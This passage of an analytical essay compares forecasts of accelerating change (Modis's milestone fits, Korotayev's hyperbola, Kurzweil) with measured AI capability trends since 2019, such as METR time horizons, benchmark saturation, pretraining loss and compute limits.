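He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, since each is among the most important events of all time. So the change a milestone brings is a constant divided by the number of years until the next one. Setting the constant to 1 reproduces his "arbitrary units" almost exactly.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Change |
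|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 0.0200 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.0222 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown in 2002 | – |

By this measure, modern physics and electricity brought 2.5 times as much change as the industrial revolution, only because the gap before the next milestone was 2.5 times as long after the industrial revolution. The calculation uses no information about what any event did. It also makes the amount of change from an event depend on the date of the next milestone, so nobody could have used it in 2002 to calculate how much change the internet had brought.

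Kurzweil objected that a shorter wait for the next milestone doesn't always mean more complexity, because mass extinctions reduced complexity. Modis replied that extinctions made room for new species, so the world was more complex than before by the next milestone.

The last two intervals in the table are almost equal, and Modis noted in 2002 that change had been fast but roughly constant during the twentieth century. Kurzweil, however, estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. At that pace, milestones should have become about 27 times as frequent between the middle of one interval and the middle of the next, but they became only 11% more frequent. If these milestones are the paradigm shifts he means, the data in his own book contradict his estimate.

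### Two fits and an estimate

Modis plotted change against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On an ordinary time axis, the curve would be flat for billions of years and then almost vertical.

He fitted two curves. On the exponential, each milestone brings 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each interval is a little less than half the previous one. On the logistic, total change follows an S-curve, and the change per milestone follows the matching bell curve:

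change = Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone's number, M is the total change that will ever occur, a is the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. The fit gave M = 0.1375, a = 0.7735 and x₀ = 27.89. At the midpoint both brackets equal 2, so the change is Ma/4, or 0.0266. This corresponds to an interval of about 38 years, the shortest possible between milestones on this curve.

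The logistic fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. The two curves differ most clearly on the interval after 1950, which the exponential puts at 29 years and the logistic at 42. The actual figure is 45. In 2012 Modis called the quality of the fit a weak argument and relied on the forecasts instead.

| Method | Next milestone after 1995 | Later milestones |
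|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 2009 | 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Logistic fit | 2033 | 2078, 2146 |
| Factor of 100 (2006) | 2008 | one every half year by about 2020, then slowing |

Modis placed the logistic's peak of change around 1990 in 2002 and in the mid-1990s in 2012.

The factor-of-100 estimate starts with the same 13.4-year interval as the exponential fit of 2002 and speeds up in much the same way until about 2020. It therefore amounts to the exponential forecast with a slowdown added at the end.

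The exponential forecast describes faster growth than an ordinary exponential. Each interval is less than half the previous one, so all the future intervals together last only about 26 years. Modis counted them from 2000 and observed that people alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place, which he considered a good reason to reject the curve. The series runs out around 2021 if counted from the internet milestone in 1995. The forecast's failure rules out growth this fast, but change could still be accelerating more gently.

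### The missing milestones and the arrival of AI

By 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. His twenty-year update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (Modis, 2020), counted three missing milestones and took their absence as confirmation that the concept of a singularity isn't needed. In a later article, he raised the count to five. He suggested the milestone of 2033 might combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars.

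The missing milestones are strong evidence against the exponential fit but only weak evidence for the logistic, because any process that produced fewer milestones would have passed the same test. Modis himself also judged whether a milestone had occurred.

Modis changed his verdict in 2025. In his article on complexity and AI, he treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, the transistor and the printing press. That date is 14 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic one.

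So the date fits the logistic better, but the pace of change does not. The interval from the internet to AI is 28 years, the shortest in the series. The 2002 logistic fit had a minimum interval of about 38 years and placed the peak of change in the past. By Modis's measure, change has since risen about a third above that supposed peak.

Modis responded by refitting the curve to only the 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. The new fits raise the total amount of change by 34% to 41% and move the midpoint to about 2015. They put the next milestone between 2050 and 2052, and the following ones in 2085–92 and 2142–63.

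The new midpoint is at milestone 13.7 of 14, compared with 27.89 of 28 in 2002. Modis also fitted a list of 13 evolutionary transitions by the writer Richard Coren, and the midpoint was at 12.83, or about 1860. Each time, the curve reached its midpoint just before the last event on the list. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulated epidemics. The conclusion that we are living at the peak of change may therefore be an artifact of the method. Modis considered the agreement between 1860 and 1990 exceptionally good, although a peak in 1860 would put electricity, nuclear energy and the internet in the period when change was slowing.

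Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again forecasts a milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to bring less change than AI. He also writes that the intervals have recently been shortening more slowly. The last four in his table are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they have shortened less than they used to, but they haven't started to lengthen. He now describes the approach as a heuristic, not a precise measurement.

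Modis adds a reason to expect a slowdown that doesn't depend on the milestone curve alone. In his fit, yearly population growth peaked in 1997, 23 to 25 years before the peak of change, which is about how long a newborn needs to start contributing to society. He accepts that this doesn't prove causation. The argument also assumes that people will continue to do most of the inventing, which is less certain if the latest milestone is AI.

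### Who decides what counts

The 2025 list draws on 128 events from Sagan, Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, which supplied 25 that Modis checked and edited. Modis also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested only one or two additions each. Modis himself decided that AI belongs on the list.

In the 2026 table, Modis groups social media with AI and big data as the fourteenth milestone. This is a reasonable decision, but others would have been too. In 2012 he dismissed a suggestion that Facebook was as important as the internet, asking whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. If he had counted social media separately, with a date around 2009, the first exponential forecast would have been correct, though the next four would still have failed.

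Splitting a milestone can also change the trend. If Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, counted as a separate milestone, it would divide the 45 years between 1950 and 1995 into intervals of 21 and 24 years. Milestones would then be about twice as frequent after 1950 as before, instead of arriving at a nearly constant rate.

The same choice arises with AI. Modis can't yet calculate how much change AI has brought, because that depends on the date of the next milestone. His forecast of 0.035 to 0.036 assumes a wait of 27 to 29 years. If a future historian counts AI systems that do original research as a separate milestone, dated 2026, the figure becomes 0.33, more than nine times as high. That would favour faster-than-exponential growth, but only because the historian divided AI into two milestones.

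### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

A third reading comes from Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher in "Big History", which studies cosmic, biological and human history as one process. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's milestones and plotted their frequency against the time left until an unknown date. He then looked for the date that gave the best fit, which turned out to be 2029:

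milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This hyperbola fits the milestones with an r² of 0.999. Each time the number of years left until 2029 halves, milestones become twice as frequent. They came about once a millennium in the year 29, with 2,000 years left, and about once a century in 1829, with 200 years left. Korotayev notes that Kurzweil's book contains a drawing of such a curve a few pages after the milestone charts, but that Kurzweil calls the milestone trend exponential.

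Korotayev's hyperbola and Modis's exponential are nearly the same curve on different axes. Suppose each interval is shorter than the one before by a factor r. Adding up all the remaining intervals shows that the time left until the series runs out is r/(r − 1) times the current interval. The frequency of milestones is therefore

[r/(r − 1)] / time left

which is a hyperbola. With the factor of 2.13 from Modis's 2002 fit, the numerator is 1.9, close to Korotayev's 2.054. Growth that is exponential per milestone is hyperbolic per year.

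Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. World population stopped growing hyperbolically in the early 1970s, and he thinks the pace of change has already begun to slow in the same way. He takes the singularity date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the slowdown will continue. He therefore agrees with Modis about the future, even though his curve for the past is steeper than Kurzweil's.

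The milestones since 1995 support him on this point. Taken literally, the formula predicts milestones after the internet in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and about one a year by the end of 2026. Modis's list has only one after the internet, AI in 2023.

The best evidence that the hyperbola describes something real is a second list, of 20 "biospheric revolutions", which the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of Modis's work. Panov used entirely different, mostly Russian sources, and the two lists share only one event with more or less the same name and date. Yet his list gives almost the same formula as Modis's, with a numerator of 1.886 and a singular date of 2027. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their milestones, and began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how well the results matched. He repeats the findings in *Complexity growth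 patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024).

### Weak dates and fading memories

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent, and he had consulted them before compiling his own. Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis supplied them. One timeline was a biology professor's online post for a class. Most of the others covered only their authors' specialities, which gives some periods more weight than others. He complains that Kurzweil presented the data as 15 independent sources, even though one was an average of 13 others.

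The data are thinnest in the twentieth century, where they matter most for the forecasts. Of the twelve lists besides Modis's own, only Sagan's covers that century, and it puts everything from modern technology to space probes into a single entry. Modis says he added his own list partly to fill this gap. The 45-year interval that separates the logistic from the exponential therefore depends mainly on two dates he chose. One of them is debatable, since scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, not 1995.

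Older dates are even less certain. In the 2002 list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. The 2026 table reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. Such revisions hardly affect Modis's forecasts, because changes that far back are tiny on his scale. A twofold error in one date also hardly affects Korotayev's r², because his data range from billions of years to decades.

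A more basic objection is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis raised it himself in his 2012 chapter, writing that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern. He later recalled that the editor had vehemently opposed his raising it.

The way people choose milestones would also explain the hyperbola. Even if nothing has accelerated, people may choose milestones so that each is about half as old as the one before. The interval after each milestone is then half its age, and the frequency of milestones is 2 divided by their age. This is Korotayev's formula with the singular date at the present. Two people working independently would get the same result if both left out older events in the same way, so the match between Panov's list and Modis's can't rule this out.

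Earlier calculations of a singular date mostly point in the same direction. In 1909, Korotayev mentions, the American historian Henry Adams calculated two dates, 1921 and 2025. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981 in a 2001 publication, and Panov's own method gave 2004, a year after he first presented his list. All of these dates except 2025 are within about 20 years of the time of writing, as the memory explanation predicts.

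In 2025 Modis answered his own earlier objection. He argues that people remember the greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the period since the Renaissance, which is too short for them to have forgotten one. This is plausible for events such as the industrial revolution. But relying on that period leaves only five intervals, of 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, to determine where the curve bends, and two of them depend on how one counts the internet and AI.

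## AI capabilities since 2019

Kurzweil's forecast is about machine intelligence, and computing power matters only as a means to it. Since 2019, researchers have collected enough measurements of AI capabilities to plot growth curves, and they now argue about these curves much as Kurzweil and Modis argued about theirs.

### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, mainly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

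METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, who reanalysed the data, count 228 tasks. For 29% of them METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

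ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

This is a logistic curve, but it relates success to task length and involves no assumption about growth over time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the estimates don't use release dates, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is an empirical finding, which they don't challenge.

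The formula also allows a singularity without infinite ability. If a model succeeded more than half the time and did equally well on long and short tasks, β would be zero and its horizon would be infinite.

In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR later enlarged its set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but 131 days from 2023 on, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. A later forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

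### The increase since GPT-4

The table starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Most of the horizons come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, and its uncertainty range comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

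| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 2.7–10.4 hours | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 180 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | – | 240 |

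A hundred times GPT-4's horizon is 6 hours and 40 minutes. Opus 4.6, released less than three years after GPT-4, is the first model in the table to exceed that level, though its range runs from 75 to 990 times GPT-4's horizon. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it has few long tasks left that the best models fail. The increase has therefore probably passed a factor of 100, but by an unknown amount. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of a later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

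The meaning of a factor of 100 also depends on the unit. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's four minutes is near the start of this range. A model therefore had to improve relatively little to get from 4 minutes to 30, a factor of 7.5, and the rise from 30 minutes to 16 hours is only 32-fold. The choice of unit mattered in the same way for Modis's seedling.

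Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, but METR finds that they have followed a very similar trend, so his objection affects the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges the growth rate using OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. He finds that the 80% horizon on real work there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but METR also finds that AI does worse on messier tasks, so a hundredfold gain on its tests may not mean an equal gain at work.

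Starting from GPT-4 fits Kurzweil's 2024 book, which puts the steepening in the early 2020s. Others put the knee later. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that the best models of the previous November had improved only incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became solvable. This supports the reading of the knee as a threshold, which Kurzweil offered Kelly, but nobody can identify such a threshold in advance.

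If the knee was in November 2025, Modis's bound is still untested. A hundred times Opus 4.5's horizon is 483 hours, or about three months of full-time work. At one doubling every 131 days, models would reach that horizon in the spring of 2028.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and present the fit as evidence that the data don't rule out a plateau.

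The ceiling is twice the level at the midpoint, so we can estimate it from the horizons of mid-2025. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread on METR's results, puts OpenAI's o3, released in April, at about 90 minutes. METR originally estimated 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. If the curve's midpoint is between these two values, its ceiling is between 3 and 4.6 hours. The newer estimate for GPT-5 is about 3 hours, probably because the set of tasks is larger, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to at most 6 hours.

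METR added Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, eleven days after the date on the paper. The low end of that estimate's range is still below 6 hours, but Mythos Preview followed within three months at about 16 hours, so the simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast.

The sigmoid fit had two warning signs. Its midpoint fell just before the end of the data, as in the simulated epidemics of Sandberg and colleagues and in Modis's milestones. It also minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models had nearly all the influence on the curve. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts for more than predicting zero for GPT-4's four-minute horizon. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

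METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data would produce very different ceilings. The second reason is correct, but it also means METR cannot rule out a ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss, which multiplies two sigmoids. One represents the base language model, which learns by predicting text, and has its midpoint in November 2024. The other represents the later training that teaches the language model to reason step by step before answering, and has its midpoint in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's published horizons stop in May, which is too early to test the forecast.

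They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly each time one component passes its midpoint. On a logarithmic chart such a curve bends downwards, whereas METR's has bent upwards since 2023. Their forecast plateaus because it allows for only two technologies. They accept that another breakthrough as large as reasoning would postpone the plateau, and that the data can't show whether one will come. Kurzweil and Modis have the same disagreement about cascades.

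### Scores that stop at 100%

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so scores have to level off as they approach 100%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That score can still grow by a factor of at most 1.06.

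That ceiling belongs to the test. Suppose the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between a model's ability A and the problem's difficulty D:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)))

Even if ability rises by the same amount every month forever, the score on equally difficult problems follows an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

In this formula, going from 40% to 94% multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 23.5. An equal gain in ability over the next nine months would multiply them by 23.5 again, but the score would rise by fewer than 6 percentage points, to 99.7%, compared with 54 points the first time. Neither the steep part of the curve nor the later flattening is therefore evidence that ability is exploding or nearing a limit.

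METR designed the time horizon to avoid this problem, since task length has no upper limit. In practice, the same problem arises once models can complete nearly all of METR's longest tasks.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is a measure that doesn't depend on any set of tasks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

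In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI reports that this seemingly small improvement was enough for groundbreaking mathematical results to begin to appear at 0.76. Nobody had predicted which capabilities would emerge at which loss.

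Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to that range at the new rate, and about three years at the old one.

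The sevenfold ratio depends partly on how slow the earlier period was. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The figures give this some support. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart, so the recent pace is at most about twice that fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation.

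thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions another concern, that the figures may not allow for a change in 2024 in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress. It can't explain a bend in 2026.

The acceleration is hard to reconcile with the model of Ge and colleagues, in which base models passed the midpoint of their S-curve in November 2024. Their account fits 2023 to 2025, when the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. But pretraining progress then sped up, so the apparent top of the S-curve was a pause.

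Models kept getting more capable during the pause. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news story on Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either (0.876) but scores 137, below o3.

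Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but OpenAI doesn't know where it is. If the floor were 0.6, models would already have removed 59% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss, and loss could keep falling from 0.76 at the present pace for only another year. If it were 0.3, they would have removed a third, and the pace could last almost three more years. Neither floor would set a known limit on ability, because OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

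### AI as a tool for building AI

Kurzweil attributes acceleration to each stage building better tools for the next. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for this effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and credited about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

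In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation, observing that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI could contribute little to research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, which may be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. A one-off gain would raise the exponential growth rate once, while Kurzweil's feedback should keep raising it.

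### How forecasters did

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic.

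Todd's own forecasts were too low partly because he assumed the faster progress since 2024 might return to the older trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar error in forecasting METR's time horizon. The forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, which was already above the long-run trend, but by February Opus 4.6 had made the forecast look too low.

These results are evidence against the prediction that AI would level off by now, but 18 months of underestimates can't show how far the growth will go. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

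### Chips, power and money

Any near-term ceiling on AI would probably come from its inputs. Chips don't yet seem to limit the size of a single training run. IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. The largest AI data centre, at about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, could perform 10²⁶ operations in under 19 hours at its theoretical peak, or in about two days at 40% of that peak. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the total supply of chips matters more than the size of one run.

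That supply has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate used earlier for supercomputers. At that rate, it would grow 100-fold in five years. Higher spending would contribute a factor of about 13, and better chips a factor of about 7.

Power would become a serious constraint on the way to a hundredfold increase. NVIDIA's H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a data centre with 1.5 million of them would need about a gigawatt for the chips alone. A hundred such sites would use roughly a fifth of the electricity the United States now consumes. Newer chips perform more computation per watt, which delays the limit but does not remove it.

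AI revenue and spending have the clearest limit, which is the size of the economy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year. A hundred times that is $10 trillion, about a third of US economic output. Spending on AI chips has been growing by about 68% a year, and at that rate it would rise a hundredfold in nine years. That growth will have to slow before then unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, as Kurzweil expects.

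If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving at their recent rate, the computing power sold each year would still rise by 49% a year, doubling every 21 months instead of every nine. A limit on spending would therefore slow the growth of computing power well before stopping it, and better training methods could still make AI more capable with the same number of chips.
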